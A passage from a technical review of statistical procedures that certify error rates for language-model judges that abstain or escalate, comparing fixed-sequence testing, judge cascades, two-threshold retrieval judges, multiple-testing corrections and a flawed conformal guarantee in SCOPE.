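A sound fix is to start at a looser threshold. In their ImageNet experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images. At their settings, a threshold that accepts 25 can pass with one error. Their general proof does not quite cover this rule, because the starting point then depends on the calibration images, though only on their confidence scores and not on their errors. Measuring coverage needs no human labels, so a user can avoid this problem by running the judge on some unlabelled items outside the calibration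 set and starting at the threshold that accepts, say, a fifth of them.

How far to move the starting threshold depends on the sample. A judge that errs on 2% of the verdicts accepted at the first threshold is well within a tolerance of 10%, but if that threshold accepts only 22 calibration items, the judge has just a 64% probability of passing. With 100 accepted items, the probability rises to 98%. Starting too loosely is also risky, because the first threshold may already be unsafe and the search never goes back to stricter ones.

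A user who can't decide where to start may choose k starting points and run each search at level δ/k. Each search can make its first mistake only at the first unsafe threshold at or after its starting point, so the union bound keeps the total probability of a mistake at or below δ. This divides δ by k instead of M, but the resulting level can still be too strict. The table applies four procedures to the 1,000 invented quiz answers introduced at the beginning, with α = δ = 0.05. Their p-values were 11.8% at a threshold of 0.95, 3.6% at 0.90 and 55% at 0.80.

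| Procedure | Level of each test | Certified threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni over five thresholds | 1% | none | 0% |
| Fixed sequence from 0.95 | 5% | none | 0% |
| Fixed sequence from 0.90 | 5% | 0.90 | 40% |
| Fixed sequences from 0.95 and from 0.90 | 2.5% | none | 0% |

A user gets a certificate only if they decided beforehand to start at 0.90. If they switch to 0.90 after seeing 0.95 fail, they have tested two thresholds, each at the full δ, and the guarantee no longer holds.

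Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a more flexible family of procedures called sequential graphical testing. Each threshold starts with a share of δ, and when a threshold passes, its share moves to others along preset links. In a fixed sequence, the first threshold starts with all of δ, and each pass moves it to the next threshold. If the user instead divides δ among the thresholds in the list, a failure loses only the share accumulated so far, and later thresholds can still be tested at a stricter level than δ.

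### Simulated annotators

Coverage depends on how well the confidence score separates right verdicts from wrong ones, whatever order the user tests the thresholds in. Jung and colleagues found that the usual scores overstate agreement with people. When GPT-4-turbo judged chat responses from AlpacaEval, the probability it gave its own verdict differed from the actual rate of agreement by about 22 percentage points on average.

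Their replacement, simulated annotators, imitates a panel of people. The system prompts the judge five times, each time with five example judgements from a different human annotator, and averages the probabilities for each response. The response with the higher average is the verdict, and its average is the confidence, which is low if the prompts lead to different choices. This reduced the average gap to 9.5 points on AlpacaEval, and from 19.6 to 3.9 points on TL;DR, a collection of human preferences between summaries of online posts.

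Most of that improvement remained when Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' choices in the examples with coin flips. The gap still fell to 11.3 points on AlpacaEval and 7.9 on TL;DR. Averaging over varied prompts apparently reduces the judge's overconfidence even without human choices to imitate. For coverage, how well confidence ranks the verdicts matters more than the gap, because calibration on labelled data corrects a uniformly inflated score. A common measure of ranking is the chance that a right verdict gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. On TL;DR, that chance was 73.1% for the plain probability, 73.4% with coin-flip labels and 75.5% with real ones, so the small gain came almost entirely from the real labels.

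On the Chatbot Arena data described below, using five simulated annotators instead of one raised coverage from 60.9% to 63.2% but more than quadrupled the cost of the model calls.

The items on which the judges abstained were also harder for people. Jung and colleagues collected three to five new human judgements on each of 600 comparisons. On average, 90% of annotators agreed with the majority on comparisons the system had accepted, against 82% on those where it had abstained. The two groups did not differ significantly in the length of the responses or their overlap in wording.

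### Passing items up a cascade

The full method uses several models as judges, starting with a cheap one that evaluates every comparison. If its confidence is below its threshold, the comparison goes to a stronger and more expensive model. If the last model's confidence is also below its threshold, the system abstains.

Each judge needs its own threshold, and the appendix of *Trust or Escalate* calibrates these thresholds one at a time. The first judge's threshold comes from the whole calibration set. The procedure then removes the comparisons that this judge accepted and calibrates the second judge on the rest, and so on. It divides δ equally among the judges, so with three judges and δ = 0.1, each search runs at a level of about 0.033. Each search uses the same level for every threshold it tests.

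The probability that any of the three judges gets an unsafe threshold is at most 3 × δ/3 = δ. If all three thresholds are safe, so is the cascade, because its error rate is a weighted average of the three judges' error rates on the items they accept, and an average cannot exceed the largest of the values averaged. The cascade is therefore safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

This proof treats the first judge's threshold as fixed when analysing the second judge, although both thresholds were determined from the same calibration set. Calibrating each judge on a separate part of the labelled data removes this problem but leaves less data for each. Sample size is a constraint even without a split. At a level of 0.033 and a tolerance of 10%, a judge needs 33 error-free verdicts to be of any use, up from 22, and later judges receive only the comparisons that earlier ones left undecided.

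### What the cascade achieved

Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo with 500 calibration comparisons and δ = 0.1. They repeated each experiment on 1,000 random splits into calibration and test data. A run succeeded if agreement with people on the test comparisons reached the target, which was 90% for TL;DR and 85% for Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two chatbots. The Chatbot Arena set held about 5,200 comparisons.

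| Method | Coverage, TL;DR | Successful runs, TL;DR | Coverage, Chatbot Arena | Successful runs, Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, all verdicts accepted | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, confidence of at least 1 − α | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold set by the observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade with fixed-sequence testing | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

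The baseline in the third row has no confidence bound. It takes the loosest threshold at which the error rate observed in calibration stays below α. The true rate at that threshold is about as likely to be above the observed rate as below it, so the baseline misses the target in about half the runs. The cascade met the target in over 90% of runs on both data sets, with similar coverage. But the cascade differs from the baseline in both the test and the number of judges, so the two points of coverage it lost on TL;DR can't be attributed to the guarantee alone. On Chatbot Arena, the extra judges added more coverage than the stricter test removed.

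Models cheaper than GPT-4 supplied most of the accepted verdicts. GPT-4 supplied 43.5% of them on TL;DR and 17.5% on Chatbot Arena. With a target of 80% agreement with people on Chatbot Arena, a cascade with one prompt per judge covered 77.6% of comparisons at about a fifth of the cost of asking GPT-4 every time. Replacing GPT-4 with Mixtral, a larger model from the makers of Mistral-7B, reduced coverage to 68.3% and the cost to about an eighth. GPT-4 on its own agreed with people on 77.8% of the comparisons. On Auto-J, which also allows ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 63.2% of the time. The cascade met an 80% target there in 90.2% of runs, with 42.6% coverage.

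The average agreement is harder to reconcile with the procedure. At 63.2% coverage, the cascade accepts about 316 of the 500 calibration comparisons. Even a single threshold tested at the full δ would pass at the 85% target only with about 38 or fewer errors in those 316, or at least 88% agreement. Three judges tested at δ/3, each on part of the data, would need even higher agreement. Yet agreement on the test comparisons averaged 85.8%. Jung and colleagues treat the success rate of about 91% as what δ = 0.1 should produce, but a procedure that divides δ among three judges should normally succeed more often. The experiments may have used a looser test than the one in the appendix. If so, the full procedure would reach lower coverage than the table shows.

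In practice, users often calibrate on outputs from known models and then evaluate new ones, which the guarantee does not cover. Jung and colleagues tested this by splitting the Chatbot Arena comparisons so that no chatbot appeared in both the calibration and test sets. At the 85% target, coverage fell to 55.4%, and 91.0% of runs still succeeded. At a 90% target, coverage was 31.8% and 90.7% of runs succeeded. This was a mild change, because the queries and human labels still came from the same source. New kinds of questions or different annotators could make the results worse.

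All three judges date from 2023 and 2024. The proof does not depend on the model, but current models would probably agree with people more often and reach higher coverage. No judge can agree well with people where people themselves disagree about the labels.

### Is monotonicity a key assumption?

Jung and colleagues write that the error rate tends to rise as the threshold falls, which "allows" them to use fixed-sequence testing. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* goes further, calling this monotonicity "a key assumption" of such procedures and saying that real judges violate it. The evidence for the violations is sound. On 500 additional AlpacaEval comparisons judged by GPT-4, agreement with people did not always rise with the confidence from simulated annotators. With the small model Llama3-8B on Chatbot Arena, raising the threshold sometimes lowered agreement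 among the accepted verdicts.

The guarantee does not need the monotonicity assumption, however. The argument with t* does not depend on the shape of the error curve, and Angelopoulos and colleagues state that any order gives valid error control. If the curve dips and rises, the search may stop early and certify little or nothing, which reduces coverage, but the probability of a false certificate stays at or below δ.

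A better ranking of verdicts is still useful for that reason, and the paper proposes learning one. The system prompts the judge with many sets of example judgements and passes the resulting probabilities to a small neural network, which outputs a single confidence. The network is trained on pairs of verdicts, one that agreed with people and one that did not. It incurs a loss unless it ranks the right verdict above the wrong one by some margin. A wide margin separates the verdicts more clearly but is harder to achieve on noisy data, so the procedure adjusts the margin during training.

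A theorem in the paper bounds the share of pairs that the network will rank wrongly on new data. This bound does not guarantee that the error curve is monotone, since a score can order most pairs correctly and still have a cluster of errors at the top. But in a simulation with 10,000 trials, adding noise to a confidence score increased both the share of misranked pairs and the number of places where the curve moved the wrong way, so the two tend to rise together.

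The learned score ranked verdicts better than simulated annotators for every judge and data set tested. With Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval, the share of misranked pairs fell from 42% to 34%. But training took about 3,000 additional examples for each data set, six times the size of the calibration set. As the paper defines the input, five annotators with five examples each also give 155 possible sets of examples, whereas simulated annotators use 5 prompts.

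The paper then tested the learned score in two cascades, one made up of Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B, and the other of Mistral-7B, Llama3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B. The tests used a target of 85% agreement, 500 calibration items, δ = 0.1 and 1,000 random splits. The table gives the share of successful runs. HH-RLHF is a collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers.

| Data set | Llama3-8B cascade, simulated annotators | Llama3-8B cascade, learned score | Mistral-7B cascade, simulated annotators | Mistral-7B cascade, learned score |
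|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 94.8% | 72.8% | 82.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 46.9% | 51.6% | 37.0% | 42.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 92.7% | 74.0% | 77.9% |
| TL;DR | 73.6% | 79.2% | 59.0% | 64.3% |

The learned score did better in all eight comparisons, with equal or higher coverage each time. But with δ = 0.1, at least 90% of runs should succeed whichever score the cascade uses, and the learned score reached that level in only two comparisons.

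Part of the shortfall may come from counting runs with no accepted verdicts as failures. Such runs can occur when a non-monotone score makes the search stop before it certifies any threshold. *Trust or Escalate* seems to count them this way, since it lists a baseline with 0% coverage as having 0% success. Some runs may also have missed the target by chance, because a finite test set gives only an estimate of the true error rate.

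These explanations do not explain the most extreme result. On HH-RLHF, with the judges' plain probabilities as the confidence score, the two cascades accepted 58.6% and 72.3% of comparisons on average and met the target in 0.0% of runs. The cascades therefore certified thresholds, and these were too lenient practically every time. A valid test on random splits of one data set cannot fail this often, whatever the shape of the error curve. Either the calibration and test comparisons came from different distributions, or the experiment applied the stopping rule differently from the formula. A user who sees success rates far below 1 − δ should look for a fault of this kind before training a better confidence score.

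## Searching two thresholds at once: Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain

Fixed-sequence testing needs thresholds arranged in a single sequence so that the search can stop at the first failure. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, which Badshah and colleagues published in August 2026, describes a judge that uses two thresholds together. The possible pairs form a grid rather than a single sequence, and the system searches the whole grid for the pair with the highest coverage.

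### Two chances to reach a verdict

The judge marks a language model's answer to a factual question as "True" or "False", first from memory. Its uncertainty, U₁, is the entropy of the probabilities it gives the two words. Entropy is lowest when one word gets nearly all the probability and highest when the two are equally likely. If U₁ is above a threshold t₁, the system sends the question to a web search engine, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. This second verdict has its own uncertainty, U₂, and its own threshold, t₂. The routing rule is:

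- accept the memory verdict if U₁ ≤ t₁;
- accept the search verdict if U₁ > t₁ and U₂ ≤ t₂;
- abstain otherwise.

Because the thresholds limit uncertainty, lower values are stricter.

For calibration, the system computes both verdicts for every labelled item. For each pair of thresholds it counts the items it would accept by either route, m(t₁, t₂), and the errors among them, w(t₁, t₂). An error is a wrong memory verdict on an item accepted from memory, or a wrong search verdict on an item accepted after a search. The system computes the Clopper–Pearson bound from these pooled counts and picks the pair that accepts the most items while keeping the bound within the tolerance:

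maximise m(t₁, t₂) subject to BetaInv(1 − δ; w + 1, m − w) ≤ α

Suppose that, out of 1,000 labelled items, a pair of thresholds accepts 300 memory verdicts with 9 errors and 400 search verdicts with 46 errors. The total is 55 errors in 700 verdicts, and the upper bound on the error rate at δ = 0.05 is about 9.7%. The pair therefore passes at a tolerance of α = 10%, although 11.5% of the accepted search verdicts are wrong. In the cascade of *Trust or Escalate*, each judge had to meet the tolerance on the items it accepted. Here only the combined verdicts have to meet it, so the error rate on questions that needed a search may be above α.

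The second attempt greatly raises coverage. When the small model Qwen3-8B both wrote and judged the answers to HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, coverage at α = 0.20 rose from 5% with memory alone to 74%. Much of the gain on this data set came from the second prompt. A variant that used the search prompt without search results reached 57%, and at α = 0.10 it covered 9%, compared with 4% for the full system. Badshah and colleagues credit the retrieved evidence and state that variants without retrieval reached at most 7%, which is inconsistent with the 57% in their own table.

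### What the proof covers

Badshah and colleagues prove that the binomial bound holds for any pair of thresholds fixed in advance. The argument is the same as for one threshold, as long as each question always returns the same search results.

But the system uses a pair that it found by searching the calibration data. Every distinct uncertainty value in that data is a candidate threshold, so 1,000 calibration items can give 1,000 values of t₁ and 1,000 of t₂, or a million pairs. As with a single threshold chosen after seeing the data, the bound for one fixed pair does not account for the search. Badshah and colleagues write in the abstract that the guarantee carries over to two thresholds without additional assumptions, but in Appendix D.4 they concede that certifying the selected pair requires accounting for the search.

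For a judge that uses only its memory, "Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain" gives a safer rule, under which a threshold qualifies only if it and every stricter threshold pass. This is fixed-sequence testing, which is valid at the full δ because an ordered list of thresholds has only one first unsafe threshold.

The rule does not carry over to a grid. Neither of the pairs (0.1, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.2) is stricter than the other, so there can be many unsafe pairs for which every stricter pair is safe. Each of those unsafe pairs is a separate chance of a false certificate. Raising t₁ admits extra items, but it also replaces the search verdict with the memory verdict on some items the system would have accepted anyway, so the error rate can rise or fall.

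The single-threshold rule comes from *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), a method that filters a model's own answers to questions. The final version appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026. *COIN* applies no correction for multiple testing. The rule is sound without one because it stops at the first failure. Wang and colleagues give a different reason, arguing that the rule "circumvents" Bonferroni because the error rate typically rises as the threshold loosens.

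The distinction matters because the paper also gives a shorter version of the rule, which takes the largest threshold whose bound is within the tolerance. Under that version, the search continues after a failure, so the guarantee no longer holds, even when the true error rate rises steadily.

### What a full correction costs

As an alternative, Badshah and colleagues offer a Bonferroni correction that divides δ by the number of threshold pairs. They note that the pairs come from the data, which an ordinary union bound does not allow, and propose dividing by N² instead, where N is the number of calibration items. A complete proof also leaves the two items that supply t₁ and t₂ out of the counts, much as the rank argument in *Certified by Abstention* does for one threshold. Leaving them out makes almost no difference with 1,000 items.

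They compared the two procedures on four sets of 2,000 questions, with Qwen3-8B as both the answering model and the judge. They used 100 random splits, each with half the items for calibration and half for testing, and set δ = 0.05. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, labelled the answers instead of people by comparing each one with the reference answers, so the guarantee limits disagreement with that model. The table gives mean coverage without and with the correction. NQ-Open consists of questions that people typed into a search engine.

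| Tolerance α | TriviaQA | PopQA | NQ-Open | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.12 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.63 → 0.01 | 0.87 → 0.00 | 0.02 → 0.00 | 0.04 → 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.91 → 0.64 | 1.00 → 0.93 | 0.24 → 0.00 | 0.49 → 0.00 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 → 0.93 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.82 → 0.05 | 0.74 → 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.80 | 0.96 → 0.72 |

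The same correction leaves coverage unchanged in some settings and removes nearly all of it in others. At α = 0.20, coverage falls by 7 percentage points on TriviaQA but from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open. At α = 0.10, the correction reduces coverage on PopQA from 87% to zero, although Badshah and colleagues describe PopQA as one of the easier datasets, where the correction reduces coverage very little.

Dividing δ among a million pairs leaves 0.00000005 for each. For a pair that accepts all 1,000 calibration items, the binomial test then allows the following numbers of errors.

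| Tolerance α | Errors allowed without correction | Errors allowed with a million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 84 | 52 |
| 0.15 | 131 | 92 |
| 0.20 | 178 | 135 |
| 0.25 | 227 | 179 |

The correction acts much like lowering the tolerance by five percentage points. A corrected tolerance of 25% allows about as many errors as an uncorrected 20%, and a corrected 20% allows about as many as an uncorrected 15%. Coverage was also similar, at 80% on NQ-Open and 72% on HotpotQA with a corrected tolerance of 25%, compared with 82% and 74% with an uncorrected 20%.

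The effect of the five points depends on how accurate the judge is overall. When the system accepted every item, its error rate was 12% on PopQA, 16% on TriviaQA, 22% on NQ-Open and 24% on HotpotQA. At α = 0.20 the corrected test allows 13.5%, so the system can still accept everything on PopQA and has to drop only a few items on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open it would have to find a large group of verdicts with an error rate of about 13%, but the judge's uncertainty does not separate right from wrong verdicts well enough to do this.

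Coverage on PopQA at α = 0.10 collapses for the same reason. A pair of thresholds that accepts 870 of the 1,000 items passes the uncorrected test with up to 72 errors (8.3%), but the corrected test allows only 43 (4.9%). Stricter thresholds do not help, because the test allows an even lower error rate when fewer items are accepted, and the judge was not accurate enough even where it was most confident. At α = 0.05, coverage on PopQA was already zero without any correction.

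### Whether the mean error is evidence of control

Badshah and colleagues use the uncorrected search for their main results. They argue that Bonferroni is much too strict because neighbouring threshold pairs accept almost the same items. In further defence of the uncorrected search, they report that the mean error rate on the test items stayed at or below α for all 32 combinations of answering model, judge and data set.

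The overlap is real, but it does not show that a correction is unnecessary. A mean error below the tolerance does not show this either, because δ limits how often a calibration draw produces an unsafe rule. Suppose the tolerance is 20% and the error rate is 17% in 80 of 100 splits and 22% in the other 20. The mean error is 18%, but the rule exceeds the tolerance in 20% of splits, four times as often as δ = 0.05 allows.

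The published figures are consistent with such a result. On NQ-Open at α = 0.20, the mean test error was 18%, and Badshah and colleagues report a typical standard deviation across splits of one to two percentage points. If the errors are normally distributed, about 2% of splits would exceed the tolerance with a standard deviation of one point, and about 16% with a standard deviation of two.

The test error on TriviaQA suggests that the search did make the calibration results look too good. At α = 0.15, no pair can pass with a calibration error rate above 13.1%, even if it accepts every item. The mean test error at that tolerance was 14%, which is at least 13.5% before rounding. A pair fixed in advance would have the same error rate on both halves of the data on average, but here the test error was at least 0.4 points higher, which is about a fifth of the distance between 13.1% and the tolerance.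 The true error rate may still have stayed below 15% in 95% of the splits, but averages cannot confirm it.

Counting violations is the right check, but it needs care when the test half is no larger than the calibration half. A rule that only just passes has a calibration error about 1.6 standard errors below α. The test error also has sampling noise, so the difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of about 1.4 standard errors. Even a valid procedure with δ = 0.05 can therefore show a test error above α in about 12% of splits. A larger test set reduces this noise. An experimenter can instead simulate data with a known true error rate, or compare the count with that of a procedure known to be valid.

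*COIN* indirectly counts the trials whose test error exceeds α. Wang and colleagues measure power, the share of right answers that the method accepts, and set it to zero for those trials. On the multiple-choice dataset CommonsenseQA, with the model Vicuna-13B and α = 0.25, mean power was 0.79 with the Clopper–Pearson bound and 0.92 with a bound from Hoeffding's inequality. They present this as an advantage of Hoeffding's bound.

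But Hoeffding's bound is never lower than Clopper–Pearson's for the same counts and the same δ, so it can never certify a more lenient threshold. The Clopper–Pearson version must therefore have accepted at least as many right answers in every trial. Its average can only be lower because some trials were scored as zero when their test error exceeded α, which must have happened in at least 13 of the 100 trials. That rate is well above 5% but hardly more than test noise would produce with equal halves, so it neither confirms the guarantee nor refutes it.

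*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) directly compares choosing thresholds with and without a correction for the search. Three thresholds controlled how much of its computation a language model skipped. From a grid of 6,480 combinations, the user wanted the one that used the least computation while keeping the loss of accuracy below α. The experiment used a question-answering task with 100 random splits and δ = 0.1. Picking the combination that used the least computation among those that passed their own tests, with no correction, broke the accuracy limit more often than the permitted 10%. The procedures with a correction always stayed below 10%, so test noise alone does not explain the failures. The task differs from judging, but Badshah and colleagues use the same uncorrected selection rule.

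### Corrections between the two extremes

There are valid options between no correction and a correction for a million pairs. The table shows how many errors several valid procedures allow for a pair that accepts 82% of items, as on NQ-Open, with 1,000 labelled items, α = 0.20 and δ = 0.05. The top row shows the level that the uncorrected search uses. This level is valid only for a pair fixed in advance.

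| Procedure | Level of each test | Errors allowed | Error rate allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair fixed in advance | 0.05 | 144 of 820 | 17.6% |
| Choose on 500 items, certify on the other 500 | 0.05 | 68 of 410 | 16.6% |
| Ten values of t₁, ordered test over t₂ for each | 0.005 | 134 of 820 | 16.3% |
| Grid of 25 pairs set in advance | 0.002 | 131 of 820 | 16.0% |
| Grid of 100 pairs set in advance | 0.0005 | 126 of 820 | 15.4% |
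| A million pairs | 0.00000005 | 105 of 820 | 12.8% |

**Splitting the data** is the simplest fix. The user searches one half of the labelled items freely and tests the winning pair once on the other half, much as Bourigault and colleagues did with their three cut-offs. This leaves fewer items for both the search and the test. Badshah and colleagues report the effect of a smaller calibration set only for the uncorrected search, where going from 1,000 items to 500 lowered coverage from 74% to 70% on HotpotQA at α = 0.20. The Bonferroni correction lowered it to 30%. This supports their expectation that coverage with a valid guarantee lies much nearer to the uncorrected figures, although they did not run a procedure that shows it.

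With a single test, the user has to choose a pair with some margin below the error limit. In the example, a pair with a true error rate of 16.5% passes on the second half about 54% of the time, and one at 14.5% passes about 90% of the time. If the chosen pair fails, the user has no usable pair and cannot test another at the same level.

**Pareto testing**, proposed by Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues, removes the need to commit to a single pair of thresholds. It uses the first half of the data to discard every pair that another pair beats on all objectives. For a judge, this leaves roughly one pair for each level of coverage, the one with the lowest error rate. The method sorts the remaining pairs by their p-values on the first half, from most to least clearly safe, and runs a fixed-sequence test on the second half at the full δ. A failure does not affect the pairs already certified, and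 the user can take the one with the highest coverage.

Discarding dominated combinations improves efficiency over the split that Angelopoulos and colleagues use to learn an order, because combinations with similar error rates can differ widely in how much computation they need. In experiments by Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues, Pareto testing found settings that needed less computation than those found by sorting the whole grid by p-value, on all five text classification tasks. It also gave better trade-offs when the model could abstain and the aim was to limit the loss of accuracy on accepted items while keeping both computation and abstentions low. A user of the two-threshold judge could apply the same method to minimise the number of web searches, which *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* does not do because it chooses thresholds only by coverage. *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control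 for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026) adopted Pareto testing for a system that locates several sound sources at once.

**A coarse grid** doesn't require splitting the data. Five values for each threshold make 25 pairs, and the corrected test still allows an error rate of 16.0%. As with one threshold, the values must not come from the calibration data. The third procedure in the table uses a fine grid for t₂ and only ten values for t₁. With t₁ fixed, loosening t₂ only adds items, so the pairs can again be ordered from strictest to loosest. Each value of t₁ therefore gets its own ordered test at level δ/10.

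**Bounds that hold uniformly over all thresholds** avoid counting candidates at all. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far an observed cumulative distribution can stray from the true one at any point. For a judge with one threshold, let Ê(t) be the share of all n calibration items that the system accepts and gets wrong, and Â(t) the share it accepts. Applying the inequality separately to right and wrong verdicts shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold that satisfies

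Ê(t) ≤ α · Â(t) − √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

has a true error rate of at most α. The user may pick any of them after looking at the data, however many thresholds there are.

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.043. A single threshold that accepts 820 items can then have 121 errors, or 14.8%, which is better than a correction for a million candidates but worse than a coarse grid. The margin is the same size for strict and lenient thresholds, which makes it harder for strict ones to pass. At α = 0.20, a threshold that accepts fewer than about 215 of the 1,000 items cannot pass even with no errors. For two thresholds, the user can fix ten values of t₁ and apply the inequality to each with δ/10, which allows 109 errors in 820, or 13.3%. At this sample size, that is barely better than Bonferroni over all million pairs.

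### A coarse grid in software

MAPIE's *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a worked example from a Python library for uncertainty estimates, uses a grid set in advance. Its two thresholds instead divide the judge's score for how likely an answer is to be a hallucination. Scores below the lower threshold count as "not hallucinated", scores above the upper one as "hallucinated", and the judge abstains in between. The grid has five values for each threshold, and up to 19 of the 25 combinations put the two in the right order.

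The user sets three requirements that must hold together with 90% confidence: at least 85% of the "not hallucinated" verdicts are right, at least 80% of the "hallucinated" verdicts are right, and at most 20% of items end in abstention. Each kind of verdict has its own target because the pooled error rate can be low even when one kind is often wrong. Three pairs of thresholds passed. The pair with the fewest abstentions, 0.40 and 0.50, led to abstention on 7.7% of the test items.

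The example does not name a correction for multiple testing or set one in its code, so the library's defaults apply. Anyone who adapts the code should check that setting, since the guarantee for the selected pair depends on it.

For comparison, MAPIE also picks a pair of thresholds using only the observed error rates. This pair sets both thresholds to 0.40 and never abstains. According to the accompanying text, such a choice may miss its targets on new data. Because the scores are simulated from known distributions, the true accuracy can be calculated. It is 81.25% for the "hallucinated" verdicts and about 92% for the others, so the pair was safe in this case. The controlled method rejected it because the sample did not provide enough evidence that it was safe. The pair that the controlled method certified has 7.7 points less coverage.

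### When the search results change

The proof treats the search results for a question as fixed, but the web changes. To test the effect of such changes, Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches for TriviaQA and HotpotQA about three months later. They calibrated the thresholds with the old results and applied them to test questions judged with the new ones.

The pages had changed considerably. The old and new top three overlapped by 0.47 on TriviaQA and 0.40 on HotpotQA, where 1 means the same pages in any order. The error rates hardly changed. On HotpotQA at α = 0.20, the mean error stayed at 18% and coverage fell from 74% to 72%. On TriviaQA at α = 0.10, the mean error rose from 8% to 9% and coverage from 63% to 68%. The mean error stayed below α at every tolerance.

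The engine evidently returned different pages of similar quality. The questions mostly concern settled facts, which many pages report, so the result is weak evidence about questions on current events, where the right answer may change between calibration and use. The test also covered only one judge. Like the main experiments, it reported mean errors but not how many of the 100 splits exceeded the tolerance.

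## A guarantee on average instead of with high probability: SCOPE

*SCOPE*, by Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, is a method for judges that compare two responses. It limits the error rate only on average over calibration sets, which is a weaker guarantee than one that holds with high probability. The user sets a tolerance α but no failure probability δ. The mean test errors in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, which appeared six months later, are more direct evidence about this weaker kind of guarantee. They could not show that the system kept a high-probability guarantee.

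### The calibration rule

For each comparison, let A be 1 if the system accepts the verdict and 0 if it defers to a person. Let W be 1 if the verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. The guarantee is

E[A · W] / E[A] ≤ α

where E denotes an average over both new items and random draws of the calibration set. Expected errors divided by expected acceptances must not exceed the tolerance.

A ratio is unstable when the system accepts few items, so *SCOPE* multiplies both sides by E[A] and rearranges:

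E[A · (W − α)] ≤ 0

The expression in brackets is an item's loss, which is 0 for a deferred item, 1 − α for an accepted wrong verdict, and −α for an accepted right verdict. At a tolerance of α = 10%, nine accepted right verdicts offset one accepted wrong verdict.

Suppose a threshold on the judge's uncertainty accepts m calibration verdicts, of which w are wrong. Their total loss is w − αm. The rule requires this total to be −1 or lower, which amounts to adding one error to the count:

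(w + 1) / m ≤ α

The system uses the loosest threshold that meets this condition. For a tolerance of 10%, ten accepted verdicts without an error are enough, whereas the Clopper–Pearson bound at δ = 0.05 requires 29.

The −1 is the finite-sample correction. It accounts for one future item, whose loss is unknown but is at most 1 − α. The total loss over the n calibration items and the future item is then at most −1 + (1 − α) = −α, which is below zero. Under exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of these n + 1 items is equally likely, the future item's expected loss equals the expected average loss over all n + 1 items, so it is also below zero.

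That conclusion does not follow. The averaging argument needs a threshold that depends on all n + 1 items in the same way, but the rule chose this threshold for its good results on the calibration items, without using the future item.

The theorem is false as stated. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of items at every level of confidence, and the tolerance is 10%. No threshold is safe, but the rule accepts one if the judge's ten most confident calibration verdicts all happen to be right, which has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. Including longer runs with a few errors, the rule accepts a threshold in about 16% of draws from a large calibration set. Whatever the system then accepts is wrong 20% of the time, so expected errors divided by expected acceptances is 20%, twice the stated limit. *SCOPE* takes its calibration rule from *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025), whose proof contains the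 same step.

### The missing condition

For the averaging step, Wang and colleagues cite *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), which bounds an expected loss under the extra condition that a stricter threshold never increases any item's loss. The proof uses a hypothetical threshold computed from all n + 1 items, for which the averaging is valid. The real threshold, computed from n items plus a worst-case allowance for the missing one, is always at least as strict, so by that condition its loss can't be higher.

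The loss A · (W − α) violates this condition, because a stricter threshold can raise the loss by removing right verdicts, each of which contributes −α. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum.

Their method does work for a related quantity, the share of all items that the system accepts and gets wrong. This share never rises as the threshold becomes stricter, and the rule is (w + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. In the invented set of 1,000 quiz answers, a limit of 5% allows 49 accepted errors, so the threshold of 0.80, with 30 errors, qualifies. But the limit applies to all items, and at 60% coverage, errors on 5% of all items would be errors on 8.3% of the accepted ones.

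Losses that can rise or fall as the threshold loosens also have a general repair, which replaces each item's loss with the highest value it takes at the current threshold or any stricter one. The repair is useless here because a right verdict has a loss of 0 at thresholds too strict to accept it, so its credit disappears, and without credits the total can never reach −1. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a milder repair that adjusts the average loss curve instead of each item's, but its guarantee holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows.

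*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that, in the accept-or-defer problem, the expected loss exceeds its limit by at most a term that depends on how far the threshold moves when one calibration item is left out. If the confidence score ranks items well, the threshold barely moves. In a test with 1,000 ImageNet calibration images, Angelopoulos estimated the term at 0.006.

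To make this a statement about accepted items, we have to divide the term by coverage, a step that Angelopoulos's corollary appears to omit. At 50% coverage, a term of 0.006 becomes 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. For the judge with uninformative confidence, coverage is so low that even a tiny term can account for the whole excess. In the ImageNet test, the unadjusted rule gave an accuracy just below the 90% target, and lowering the tolerance by the estimated term raised it slightly above the target. The estimate came from resampling the calibration data, and Angelopoulos leaves to future work a proof that this method is reliable.

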